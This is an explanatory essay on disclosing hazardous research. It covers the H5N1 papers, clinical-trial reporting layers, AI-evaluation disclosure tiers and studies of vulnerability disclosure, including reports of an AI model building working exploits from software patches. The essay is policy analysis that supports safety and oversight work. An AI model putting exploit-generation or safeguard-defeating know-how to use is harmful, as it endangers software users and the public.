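H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people, and by 2011 it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. It did not spread easily from person to person. That year, two teams with American government funding, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, submitted papers describing altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Until then, scientists had not known whether H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals. The findings were a warning of a possible pandemic, but the details in the papers might also have helped someone start one.

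Fouchier had already described the work at a conference in Malta in September 2011. His team says in *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (2012) that it consulted staff at its American funder beforehand and left out some details of the data. The government then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. Epstein notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025) that the board had no legal power to stop publication or require changes.

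In December the board unanimously recommended redaction. It advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but omit details that would let someone repeat the experiments, according to the *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) from NIH, the American health research agency that had funded the work. Lewis and colleagues overstate this as advice not to publish the papers. The government said it was working on a way to give the full details securely to people with a legitimate need for them.

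The board members explained their advice in a journal article, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They called the advice unprecedented in the life sciences and compared their position to that of nuclear physicists in the 1940s. They thought the world needed to know that H5N1 could become transmissible in order to prepare, but didn't need to know how to make it transmissible.

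In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to suspend this kind of research for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. The journals held back the papers while governments and scientists discussed what to do.

The World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 people in Geneva that February to find a practical solution. They read the full and redacted versions under tight security and concluded that redaction was "not viable". Public health laboratories around the world would need the missing details to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, but nobody had a system for choosing who should receive the details, delivering them and keeping them confidential. Some participants added that a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the redactions hid, because the research methods weren't new. The group preferred full publication, after a safety review and a campaign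 to explain the research to the public.

The group wasn't independent of the research. According to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012), it included Fouchier, Kawaoka and representatives of the American institute that had funded them. But its practical objection didn't depend on anyone's motives, because the promised system for secure access didn't exist.

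The American board met again at the end of March to consider the revised papers. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after further scientific revisions. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority explained that the revised papers didn't appear to describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so an attacker couldn't immediately use them. The majority was also persuaded by new information that the findings would help people monitor wild viruses, and feared that an American redaction would damage international cooperation.

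The six dissenters read the same manuscript by Fouchier and thought it did appear to describe such a virus. They also doubted that publication would help much in the near term, because existing surveillance couldn't detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread. They thought too much attention to the laboratory mutations might even distract people from more important ones in nature. So experts with full access to the paper disagreed about what it would enable as well as how to weigh the risks.

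People who were there also disagreed about why the board had changed its mind. Ken Berns, a board member, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that officials "couldn't make redaction work" because no agency would take on distributing the details. Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, complained that the American government had chosen an agenda and speakers that favoured publication. According to CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision*, a report by the research centre Osterholm headed, he believed officials cared more about escaping their dilemma than about weighing the risks.

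NIH denied this. In CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*, the agency's Amy Patterson said the board's task was to judge the revised papers and new data, not to reconsider its advice on the originals. Both Berns and Patterson may be right. The board had new evidence, but it also had to choose between publishing the details and withholding them from almost everyone who could use them for protection.

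In April the American government accepted the board's advice. But the Dutch government was still using export-control law to stop Fouchier from sending his revised manuscript to *Science*, as CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* describes. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year.

The reversal doesn't support full publication as a principle. Even the majority said that Fouchier should leave out any additional information that would let someone build a virus both highly lethal and transmissible through the air, and both sides of the board still wanted a secure way to share sensitive findings. The dispute is better evidence that redaction fails when officials attempt it at the last minute. By the time the board gave its first advice, Fouchier had lectured on the work and both papers were with journals.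 Lewis and colleagues warn that a public argument about whether to release something also reveals to attackers which approaches experts consider especially dangerous.

They recommend deciding earlier, ideally before anyone produces the dangerous information. The US government adopted a policy like this in March 2012. According to Epstein, it required funders to review risky research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, and let them refuse to pay for work whose risks they couldn't control. AI evaluators can similarly decide who may see the transcripts before a test starts, or write prompts that never call for a complete harmful answer.

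### When the reasons are secret too

Withholding also gives power to whoever decides what counts as dangerous. Crawford and colleagues complain that people can end a discussion by calling its subject an information hazard, because explaining the hazard might spread it. One expert in 80,000 Hours' collection says that a few people in biosecurity have gained a lot of influence this way. The expert thinks these people don't deserve so much trust, because they made too many mistakes where the expert could check their reasoning.

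Bostrom shares some of this suspicion. He notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and quotes Arthur Kantrowitz's argument that insiders gain status from access to secrets and so tend to see publication as a threat. He also thinks the best response to many information hazards is to ignore them, because the benefits of knowledge are so large. An AI developer deserves at least as much suspicion as Kantrowitz's insiders, since it also has a product to sell.

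However, the bird flu board showed that it's possible to explain why details should be withheld without revealing them. It told the public what kind of detail it wanted removed, what it feared and what benefits it had considered, and it later published the dissenters' reasons. Readers could follow the argument without knowing the mutations. A developer could state that it withheld a transcript because the model had given a beginner a workable method for a step that usually requires training. Outsiders still couldn't verify the claim, but they could ask how the developer had defined a beginner and whether the method was already in textbooks.

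*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* turns this into a procedure, which RAND's biosecurity centre designed for its own research, including work on AI in biology. Researchers assess the hazard before a project begins, by its midpoint and at the end. They rate the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales, and the combined rating determines how the project proceeds. Low-risk work goes ahead without restriction, while researchers on riskier projects may have to leave out methods or data. In rare cases the organisation stops the project. Managers and an independent review body check the ratings.

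An early rating is useful because researchers make it before they know whether the results will embarrass anyone. But they rate their own projects, and the *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, concedes that self-regulation can fail. Two honest teams could also rate the same finding differently, as the twelve and the six did with Fouchier's paper.

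Admitting that something is missing also carries a risk. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may conclude that the hidden idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. If a developer announced that it had withheld the biology results for one model, attackers would know which model to try first. The developer could avoid this by never mentioning the test, but then outsiders could not tell whether it was being cautious or hiding bad results, like a drug company that buries a bad trial.

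## The case for layered disclosure

Drug regulators and medical journals built up four layers of disclosure, with tighter restrictions on the more detailed layers. They never required sponsors to publish everything. Advocates of layered disclosure think AI developers should copy this system rather than publish everything. They argue that it lets people notice a buried trial without putting every page online, so a similar system could expose a buried AI test without releasing its transcripts.

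### Medicine's four layers

| Layer | Who can see it | Rule behind it | What stays protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration before the first patient enrols | Everyone | Journal editors' policy of 2005 | Most of the sponsor's detailed plans |
| Summary results, including adverse events | Everyone | US law of 2007 and its final rule | Individual patients' records |
| Clinical study report | Everyone, after redaction | European Medicines Agency's Policy 0070 | Patients' identities and some commercial information |
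| Patient-level data | Approved researchers who sign an agreement | Voluntary platforms such as YODA and Vivli | Patients' privacy |

In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that from July 2005 they would consider a new trial for publication only if the sponsor had entered it in a public registry before the first patient enrolled. An entry describes the treatment, the patients and the main outcome to be measured. Competitors may learn from it what a company is working on, but they can't learn the results, because the trial hasn't started.

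Congress added the second layer in the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, and a final rule that took effect in 2017 clarified the details. Sponsors must post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry, within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. The tables must include all serious adverse events, plus any other event that affected more than 5% of the patients in a group. Study 329 therefore could not have left a suicide attempt out of these tables for being rare, though it could still have called the attempt "emotional lability". The law exempts the earliest trials in people and small feasibility studies of devices. The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, a reprint of an article from the science magazine *Undark*, cites a 2021 estimate that the law covers under a quarter of all trials.

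The European Medicines Agency went further with Policy 0070, adopted in 2014. It publishes the clinical study reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a drug in the European Union. A company may propose removing commercially confidential passages, but the agency makes the decision. The company must also disguise details that could identify a patient. The agency was short of staff after Brexit forced it to leave London, and it suspended most of this work from late 2018 until 2023, so even a well-designed layer of disclosure can stop operating for years if the body that runs it lacks staff.

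The fourth layer contains a separate record for each patient. YODA, a project at Yale University, and Vivli, a non-profit platform, provide these records from companies that have agreed to share them. Researchers submit an analysis plan and, if reviewers approve it, sign an agreement that limits how they can use the data. They usually work inside a secure online system, much as the team that reanalysed Study 329 did.

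*Benefits and harms of Risperidone and Paliperidone*, a reanalysis of trials of two antipsychotic drugs, shows why researchers want this last layer. The researchers had clinical study reports for 35 trials, with a median length of 825 pages. But 22 of the reports listed only adverse events that affected more than 5% of a group, and the other 13 listed only those that affected more than 2%. A problem that affected one patient in a hundred could be missing from all 35. The researchers also obtained full patient-level data, including the safety listings, for 34 of the trials, so they could look for rarer events.

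### Late and missing results

Sponsors often miss the deadline for reporting summary results. In *The Lancet* in 2020, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported that only about 41% of trials due to report under American law had met it. The Good Men Project cites an analysis that found 59% of results late or missing.

Many of those sponsors report eventually, so the share of trials with no results at all is smaller. In April 2026 the FDA announced that it had found no results for 29.6% of the trials that very probably fell under the law and were past their deadline. It had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, some of them publicly funded. The law firm King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that the agency didn't disclose which years it had examined or how many of the trials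 tested drugs rather than devices. The figure therefore can't show whether compliance has improved since 2020.

Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. But Wicks and Clissold (2026) write in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* that, in their experience as lawyers, sponsors usually miss the deadline because staff leave, nobody knows whose job the report is, or the company has closed. Both explanations have examples. According to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*, the drug company Acceleron had published its missing results in a journal in 2019, behind a paywall, but had not posted them on the government's website. Ocugen had not posted a trial of an eye drug that failed to meet its main goals. The FDA counts both cases the same way in its percentage.

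The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day, so a trial that is a year late could cost its sponsor $3.65 million. DeVito helps run a website that tracks overdue trials. It estimates that the agency could have collected more than $120 billion in fines, according to The Good Men Project, but the agency has collected none. The agency first sends a private warning called a pre-notice, and Wicks and Clissold count 232 of those between 2013 and April 2026. If that fails, it can send a formal, public notice. FDA's *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* lists eight of these and no fines. The first notice is from 2021, fourteen years after the law passed. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies in October 2026.

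The letters seem to work when the agency sends them. Ocugen submitted its results within the 30 days its notice allowed, and Acceleron posted its results after the agency threatened a fine. DeVito told *Undark* that telling sponsors they were overdue might be enough to get many more results reported, but he worried that the 2,200 messages would be a one-off.

European figures are harder to reconcile. Bruckner (2026), in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*, cites a study from earlier that year in which half of Europe's drug trials were violating a new transparency law. He then reports that, according to the agency's own latest figure, fewer than 10% of the trials due to report are missing results. The figures probably differ partly because a trial that reports late breaks the law but isn't missing results. Sponsors may also have caught up after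 the agency improved its reminders in the summer. A dashboard built by a team in Poland gives a third rate, perhaps because the team can't see which sponsors have received extensions.

None of these figures measures the quality of the posted results. Bruckner notes that regulators don't appear to check whether an uploaded document contains everything the law requires, and that earlier research found some documents lacked basic outcome data. He also reports that one national regulator couldn't identify its own overdue trials until the European agency fixed the problem.

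This is a mediocre record for a layer that takes little effort to produce and is almost never dangerous. But outsiders can measure it. DeVito could count overdue trials because sponsors had registered them. Nobody can calculate what share of AI developers' dangerous capability evaluations go unreported, because there is no list of the evaluations they have run.

### What companies black out

Sponsors have also used redaction to hide parts of trials that readers need. Researchers at the Nordic Cochrane Centre, which reviews medical evidence, asked Danish authorities for 78 trial protocols that an ethics committee had approved in 2012 and 2013. Several companies brought in lawyers, and Sanofi-Aventis sued the national ethics committee and lost, according to MDedge's *Trial protocols redacted by industry sponsors*. The researchers needed three years to get everything they had asked for.

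The companies had redacted the protocols most heavily in the sections where earlier research had found the worst problems with published trials. According to the Royal Society of Medicine's *Drug trial protocol redactions by industry sponsors exposed*, these sections covered how the sponsor defined patients' outcomes, how investigators would find and analyse adverse events, and whether the sponsor could look at the data while the trial was still running. The companies had also blacked out passages about missing data, stopping a trial early and investigators' right to publish. It is hard to see how any of this would identify a patient. Peter Gøtzsche, who led the work, said his team could find no legitimate reason for the redactions.

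Gøtzsche is a longstanding critic of the industry, but Gillies O'Bryan-Tear, who works part-time for drug companies, agreed that nobody could assess a trial's ethics from documents redacted like these. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, he added that Britain had a better reputation for openness and that the European Medicines Agency has a policy on what companies may redact. The Danish protocols therefore show what companies remove when they choose for themselves, but they are poor evidence of what companies could remove if a regulator had to approve each redaction.

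Redaction has also become more common in documents that accompany articles in leading journals. In *Projecting complete redaction of clinical trial protocols (RAPTURE)*, Bomze, Goldstein and Meirson examined late-stage trials published from 2010 onwards and could obtain the protocols for 268 of them, or 57%. None of the protocols from 2010 had redactions, compared with 61% of those from 2021. In trials funded by industry, the average amount of blacked-out text rose from nothing to 3.5 pages. Greater openness may explain some of this increase, since a company that expects outsiders to read its protocol has more reason to redact it.

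Redaction also removes some of the most useful pages from clinical study reports. In the reanalysis of the two antipsychotic drugs, the researchers graded how heavily each of the 35 reports had been redacted. Three were missing only names and patient numbers. Another 29 were missing the patient narratives, short accounts of serious events that individual patients suffered. The remaining three were missing pages from the main report or some of the outcome data.

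Patient narratives are a privacy problem, because a reader might recognise a 16-year-old from a particular town who had a rare illness. But they can also reveal that a patient listed under "emotional lability" had swallowed 80 tablets. The redaction in those 29 reports may have been justified, but it removed the evidence readers would need to catch a mislabelled harm. The fourth layer matters because it lets approved researchers examine detailed records and check the sponsor's labels, while the public version stays redacted to protect patients.

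Unlike silence, redaction at least shows readers that something has been withheld. The Copenhagen researchers could tell which sections the companies had censored because the black boxes were still on the page. Readers of the Vioxx article had no such clue that three heart attacks were missing.

### Privacy, trade secrets and misuse

Medicine's layered disclosure shows that it is possible to withhold details and still keep a public record of which trials took place and what they found. But regulators designed the layers mainly to protect patients' privacy and companies' commercial interests. An AI evaluator would give a different reason for withholding a transcript in which a model helps with a weapon.

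The difference affects who should get access. YODA can approve a researcher because the main danger is that a careless or dishonest person will expose patients' data, a serious but limited harm. If a vetted expert leaked instructions for a dangerous biological procedure, the harm could be far greater and would threaten people with no connection to the study. A system for sharing AI transcripts based on YODA's rules would probably need stricter vetting, fewer readers and better computer security.

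Opioid painkillers might provide a closer comparison. Some manufacturers make tablets that are hard to crush or dissolve, so that people can't easily snort or inject them, and test how well the tablets resist tampering. A complete account of a successful attempt would tell people how to misuse the drug. If a regulator published the overall result but withheld the method for that reason, it would be doing almost exactly what advocates of layered disclosure want for AI, and would set a much better precedent than patient privacy. That precedent would cover only one narrow class of drugs, but the four general layers don't depend on it.

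### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum has proposed layers of disclosure designed with misuse in mind. Its guidance covers tests of AI models in biology and sorts 18 kinds of information into three tiers. An evaluator would publish the first tier, share the second with trusted networks and restrict the third to the few parties responsible for dealing with the risk.

| Information | Tier | Might the result change the tier? |
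|---|---|---|
| Research question | Public | No |
| Scientific domain, such as virology | Public | No |
| Type of test, with one sample question | Public | No |
| Methods used on public benchmarks | Public | No |
| Results on public benchmarks | Public | No |
| Participants' training and experience | Public | No |
| Limitations of the study | Public | No |
| Which models the evaluators tested | Public | Yes |
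| Examples of tasks | Public | Yes |
| How the evaluators calculated the results | Public | Yes |
| Main findings in general terms | Public | Yes |
| Full threat model | Trusted networks | Yes |
| Detailed methods | Trusted networks | No |
| Detailed analysis and interpretation | Trusted networks | Yes |
| How the evaluators enhanced the model | Trusted networks | Yes |
| Specific weaknesses of a model | Private | Yes |
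| Training data | Private | No |
| Private test questions | Private | No |

The Forum's footnotes qualify two of the entries marked "No", because an evaluator with a worrying result might describe the branch of biology or the participants more vaguely.

A developer that followed the public tier would fix many of the faults critics have found in model reports. Ho and Berg complained that readers couldn't tell who had carried out Anthropic's expert red-teaming, and the Forum wants evaluators to describe the participants. It also wants them to report how people performed without the model's help and to admit when a study is too small to detect an effect. Bowen and colleagues complained that most developers tested only with safeguards or only without them, and the Forum's example of a good summary gives the level of risk in both cases. But the public tier doesn't include a statement of what result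 would have changed the developer's verdict, which OpenAI left out of its report on o3.

The trusted networks in the second tier can include government agencies, selected researchers, other AI developers, important suppliers and organisations that help companies share information. The Forum would give them the full threat model, but would keep most of it private if the threat were extremely severe.

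Detailed methods also go to the second tier. The Frontier Model Forum gives uplift studies as an example of work whose methods should be shared only within trusted networks or kept private. This seems too cautious as a general rule. The researchers who ran the novice laboratory trial published its main methods, and readers need those methods to see why the result was only weak evidence that the models made no difference.

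The members' experts disagreed most openly about enhancements, the techniques evaluators use to get the best performance out of a model, such as further training on a particular subject. Many wanted developers to publish these techniques, because a score means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the evaluators tried. Others feared that the details would help attackers get the same performance. The Forum's compromise is to publish less specific information, such as how many hours the evaluators spent.

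The Forum would let evaluators share a specific third-tier weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Security researchers already handle faults in ordinary software in a similar way, and a deadline gives the developer a reason to hurry. Sharing details after a deadline would be riskier for a model that people have already downloaded, since the weakness may still be just as useful to an attacker.

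The guidance recommends naming a model that is already publicly available, even if the test revealed something dangerous, so that outside security experts can help. But its exception for exploitable weaknesses would keep the name secret, so an evaluator who finds such a weakness in a public model could cite the guidance for either choice.

Developers keep some information secret for commercial reasons. The Frontier Model Forum cites both commercial confidentiality and the danger of misuse as reasons for keeping training data private. Both reasons may be sound, but readers who notice an omission can't tell which one applies, and the Danish protocols show why they might want to know. A developer could reduce suspicion by labelling each omission as hazardous or commercial.

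A larger omission is that the tiers don't require a developer to disclose that it ran an evaluation. They apply only to information from evaluations that the evaluator has decided to report. Medicine's first layer, registration, has no counterpart here, so a developer could follow all 18 recommendations for the tests it mentions and leave out the others. Whether a registry could fill that gap safely is a separate problem.

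### Openness by default

Government institutes that test AI models favor disclosure more than the Forum does. The Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science includes bodies from France, Singapore, Canada and other countries, as well as the European Union's AI Office. Under its 2026 guidance, published by ISED, evaluators should be as transparent as possible by default and need a reason to withhold anything. The Forum, by contrast, wants information to circulate more widely only when there is high confidence that this won't create a hazard.

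Suppose a report has a paragraph on how beginners used a model, and the evaluator isn't sure whether it would help an attacker. Under the Forum's approach, that doubt is a reason to keep the paragraph within a trusted network, whereas under the institutes' approach the evaluator would publish it unless an exception applied.

Under the guidance, every evaluator should explain the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. The Forum's list omits conflicts of interest, the item a reader of the Vioxx article would have wanted first. Evaluators should also report a confidence interval with almost every score. For example, if a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its score on a new set of similar questions could plausibly fall between 74% and 89%, so a rival that scored 87 might not be any better. A developer could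 publish these intervals without revealing a single question.

Evaluators should make three exceptions to full disclosure. The first is test questions that contain dangerous knowledge, such as a question and answer about making a weapon. They can instead describe how they wrote and checked the questions, and perhaps publish invented examples. The second is what evaluators learn when they try to defeat a model's safeguards, since a complete account would show others how to do the same. The third is any test questions, even harmless ones, that developers might use to train later models, because a model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the skill they are meant to measure.

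That third problem has no real equivalent in drug trials, because publishing a trial's protocol doesn't make patients respond better to the drug. In AI testing, some secrecy makes the results more trustworthy. The guidance suggests that evaluators may have to hold back a large proportion of their questions, and that impartial outside bodies are well placed to keep them. If a developer wrote, kept and marked its own secret questions, readers would still have to trust the developer's account of the score.

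Like the Forum, the institutes distinguish three audiences. The public gets enough information to understand the results, trusted bodies such as governments can receive more sensitive material, and the developer may need the full details of a weakness to fix it. ISED calls this "layered disclosure".

The two approaches may be closer in practice than their defaults suggest. Under the second exception, evaluators should withhold from the public every feature of a test that could help someone misuse a model, and a cautious evaluator could apply that to most of a biology study. The approaches differ more on ordinary methods and statistics, which the institutes expect to be public and the Forum would often share only with its trusted networks. Neither document is binding. The institutes' guidance is a blog post by members of the network, and the Forum describes its tiers as preliminary.

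### Objections from both sides

Advocates of full publication object that these layers leave the most important choices with the developer. In medicine, American law requires the sponsors it covers to post their results, and the European Medicines Agency can refuse a redaction. Under the Forum's tiers, the company that built the model decides how dangerous a finding is and therefore who sees it, and it can make some of those decisions after seeing the results. The Danish protocols suggest how companies may use that freedom, even in an industry with more than a decade of experience of registration. If nearly a third of trials can go unreported despite a legal duty and the threat of a daily fine, the advocates see little reason to expect more from a voluntary scheme that the developers wrote themselves.

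This objection is strong against the Forum's current tiers but weaker against layered disclosure in general. A government could require developers to publish the first tier and give an outside body the final say over the rest, as Policy 0070 does for drug companies. Advocates of full publication would still not get the transcripts, and they would have to trust the outside body.

Advocates of withholding object that even the public layer reveals too much. Under the Forum's first tier, evaluators might report that they had tested a named model in virology, with beginners as participants, and found a high risk. An attacker could learn from this which model to use and for what, and that expertise may not be necessary, even though the report gives no instructions. The Forum lets evaluators omit the model's name in such a case, but a developer usually publishes results in a report on its own model,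 so readers would still know which model was tested.

The second layer also worries them, because each additional government office, rival company or supplier that receives a finding is another place someone could steal it from. As with the bird flu papers, someone would also have to run the distribution, and the Forum's guidance doesn't specify who would vet the members of a trusted network or remove a member who leaked. YODA and Vivli show that controlled access can work for medical records, but they serve researchers who mostly want to publish what they find.

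## How much does publication help an attacker?

Advocates of withholding results worry that even a table of scores could help attackers, while sceptics reply that attackers can already find most of that information. Both sides are guessing how publishing a finding would change what attackers do. Researchers have studied that question in software security for two decades, but hardly at all in biology.

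### Marginal harm

The marginal harm of a publication is the harm it adds to what attackers would have done with information already available, by making an attack more likely or more damaging. Suppose ten attackers each have a 10% chance of succeeding with search engines and textbooks, and a published report would raise that to 12%. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 1 to 1.2, so the report's marginal harm is 0.2 attacks. Blaming the report for all 1.2 would overstate its effect sixfold. A report can still add harm when every fact in it was already in a library, because it saves attackers the work of finding those facts and seeing that they matter.

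A report that helps attackers may also help software companies fix flaws, buyers choose a safer model or governments write better rules. Publication does more good than harm if these readers prevent more attacks than the report enables.

Marginal harm also depends on how soon attackers would have made the discovery themselves. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on AI and software flaws, cites a 2017 estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of secretly held flaws each year. At that rate, most flaws would stay secret for years, so publishing one would give attackers something they probably wouldn't have found. AI may be raising the rate. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the web programming language PHP within six weeks, and someone tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date. Linux's maintainers now ask people to treat any bug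 they find with an AI model as already public. If rediscovery becomes this common, publishing a flaw will add less harm, because keeping it secret would have protected fewer people.

### Attacks before and after a flaw becomes public

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider misuse software. People who find one usually report it privately to the software's maintainers and give them a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to make a repair, called a patch. Then they publish the details. Security companies record attacks, so researchers can compare attacks before and after publication.

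The most dramatic figure is a rise in attacks of up to 100,000 times after disclosure, from a 2012 study by Bilge and Dumitras that *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) summarises. They searched records from 11 million computers and identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. But that figure is the largest increase rather than a typical one, and all 18 were flaws that attackers had already found worth using. The secret attacks had also lasted an average of 312 days, and disclosure gave the victims a chance to stop them.

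Most flaws attract less interest. Another study in the same summary looked for public exploit code, which is a working demonstration of how to use a flaw, and found it for only 3,164 of 75,807 vulnerabilities, or about 4%.

A patch can help attackers too, because it shows an expert where the flaw was. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, estimated how the number of attacks changes after disclosure and after a patch. Both increase attacks in the short run, according to the summary of their work by Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*

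These before-and-after studies can't show whether a more limited form of disclosure would have been safer. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) come closer in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* by comparing attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed through a more limited process. Full disclosure made a first attack more likely, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the potential targets. However, according to a Temple University seminar summary of the study, the total volume of attacks was about the same. With full disclosure, more of the attacks came early, and the flaw stopped being useful to attackers sooner.

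So full disclosure seems to have mainly given defenders less time, with a smaller effect on the number of attacks. The lost time can still be serious, because an earlier attack is more likely to reach someone who hasn't installed the patch. But nobody assigned flaws to full or limited disclosure at random, and people who publish everything may find different kinds of flaws.

### Do deadlines speed up repairs?

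The threat of publication may also make companies repair flaws sooner. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software companies, gives them 120 days to fix a flaw. Lbath and colleagues examined 1,417 of its public notices and found that the median repair took between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Many companies seem to work to the deadline. But every company in the sample faced the same deadline, so the figures can't show how long repairs would take without one. They also cover only the flaws that companies eventually fixed.

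Google's Project Zero, another group that sets deadlines, reported 376 flaws between 2019 and 2021, and the companies responsible had fixed 351 (93%) by early 2022. The rate is much lower when finders send large batches of reports to outside maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. By November 2026 Anthropic had sent 3,216 reports directly to maintainers, who had fixed 165 of the flaws (5%). Maintainers had fixed 25% of the 1,871 flaws that Anthropic first sent to a security firm for review. Many of these reports were recent, and Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in fix rates to the method of reporting alone.

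Still, a deadline can help only if someone has the time and skill to meet it. Otherwise, publishing on the due date gives attackers the details while users have no patch to install. An AI developer that learns of a weakness in its own model is more like the companies Project Zero dealt with than like an overworked volunteer, so the threat of publication might push it to fix the weakness, though no study has tested this.

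### How AI shortens the time from patch to attack

Attackers used to need scarce expertise to turn a patch into a working attack, which gave users time to install the patch. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's models could build such attacks. They gave the models 18 recent patches for the Firefox browser. Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of the flaws, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The fixes reached users a median of 19 days after appearing in Firefox's public code. On 21 patches for Windows, whose source code is secret, the model also produced eight exploits, at an average cost of about $2,000 each.

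The researchers conclude that a lone operator could turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon. That overstates their results, since the model failed on more than half of the patches in each test. The Firefox test also used only one component of the browser, and a real attacker would have to find targets and avoid detection. All the researchers work for Anthropic, which sells the models. But even eight exploits in 12 hours would be ready long before most users installed the updates. *CyberBinGym* (2026) notes that almost two months after the disclosure of Heartbleed, a flaw in web encryption software, 3% of the leading secure websites were still vulnerable.

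Records of real attacks don't yet show a similar acceleration. Lbath and colleagues used the US cybersecurity agency's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Among those listed within 90 days of publication, the median time to listing was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. The security firm Mandiant reports that the average time from patch to first attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 5 days in 2023. By 2025 it was minus 7 days, so attacks on average began before the patch existed. Most of that fall happened before AI systems were finding vulnerabilities in real software. A few very early or very late attacks can also shift an average like Mandiant's much more than they would shift a median.

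Mosk used a natural experiment to study what happens when companies disclose many more flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Mythos Preview so they could search their own software. Their disclosures more than doubled relative to those of Chinese technology firms, which couldn't use the model. But the 13 firms Mosk studied still disclosed about 6.5 vulnerabilities a month that attackers exploited within three months, and this number didn't change relative to other large non-Chinese firms. If every published flaw gave attackers an equal chance, the number of exploited flaws should have risen along with disclosures.

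Public exploit code did increase roughly in line with disclosures, so attackers had more material, but they didn't visibly use it. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most rewarding flaws. Because the numbers are small, he can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise. The data also cover only the first months, when attackers had no access to Mythos Preview. Attackers with a similar model could work through many more flaws.

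Defenders can also use AI to write patches. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) compared AI systems' scores for attack and repair on vulnerabilities that weren't public. Repair scored higher in two of the five test environments and attack scored higher in three, where the widest gap was 0.60 for attack against 0.08 for repair. Each environment had at most 14 paired comparisons, which is too few to show which side AI helps more.

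All of this evidence is about disclosing specific flaws. It applies directly when an AI model finds a new flaw during a cyber evaluation, but most published results are scores. Readers who learn that Mythos Preview finished a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts don't learn how to break into anything. The score might still attract attackers to the model, an effect that studies of patches and exploits can't measure.

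### The al-Qaeda memo

Writers on attention hazards in biology often rely on one internal al-Qaeda memo, which became public by accident. ArtsJournal (2004) relays the account of Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter in Afghanistan who paid $1,100 for two used computers after his laptop was smashed. Someone had stolen them from al-Qaeda's central office in Kabul in November 2001, the night before the city fell. The Taipei Times (2002) reports that an American intelligence official confirmed al-Qaeda had apparently used one of them.

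The files included plans for a chemical and biological weapons project code-named "curdled milk". Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*, which summarises the *Journal*'s report, describes the April 1999 memo as apparently by Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's deputy leader. The author wrote that al-Qaeda noticed these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that they were easy to make.

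This is rare evidence of an attention hazard in an attacker's own words. But he wrote that al-Qaeda first noticed the weapons because of repeated public alarm about how easy they were to make, rather than because of a scientific paper or test results. The memo also cites articles from *Science* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to Cullison's account in *The Atlantic*, so published research may have helped once the group was interested. Removing the technical details from the public warnings wouldn't have made the weapons less tempting, but an accurate account of how hard they are to make might have. One of 80,000 Hours' biosecurity experts made this argument about stories of weapons built in garages.

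The memo also can't show what al-Qaeda would have done without the warnings. Osama bin Laden had called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty, so the group might have considered biological weapons anyway. Al-Zawahiri was arguing for the weapons to a colleague and may have exaggerated how much the enemy feared them. If a warning deterred other plotters, or they never noticed it, they would have had no reason to write a memo about it.

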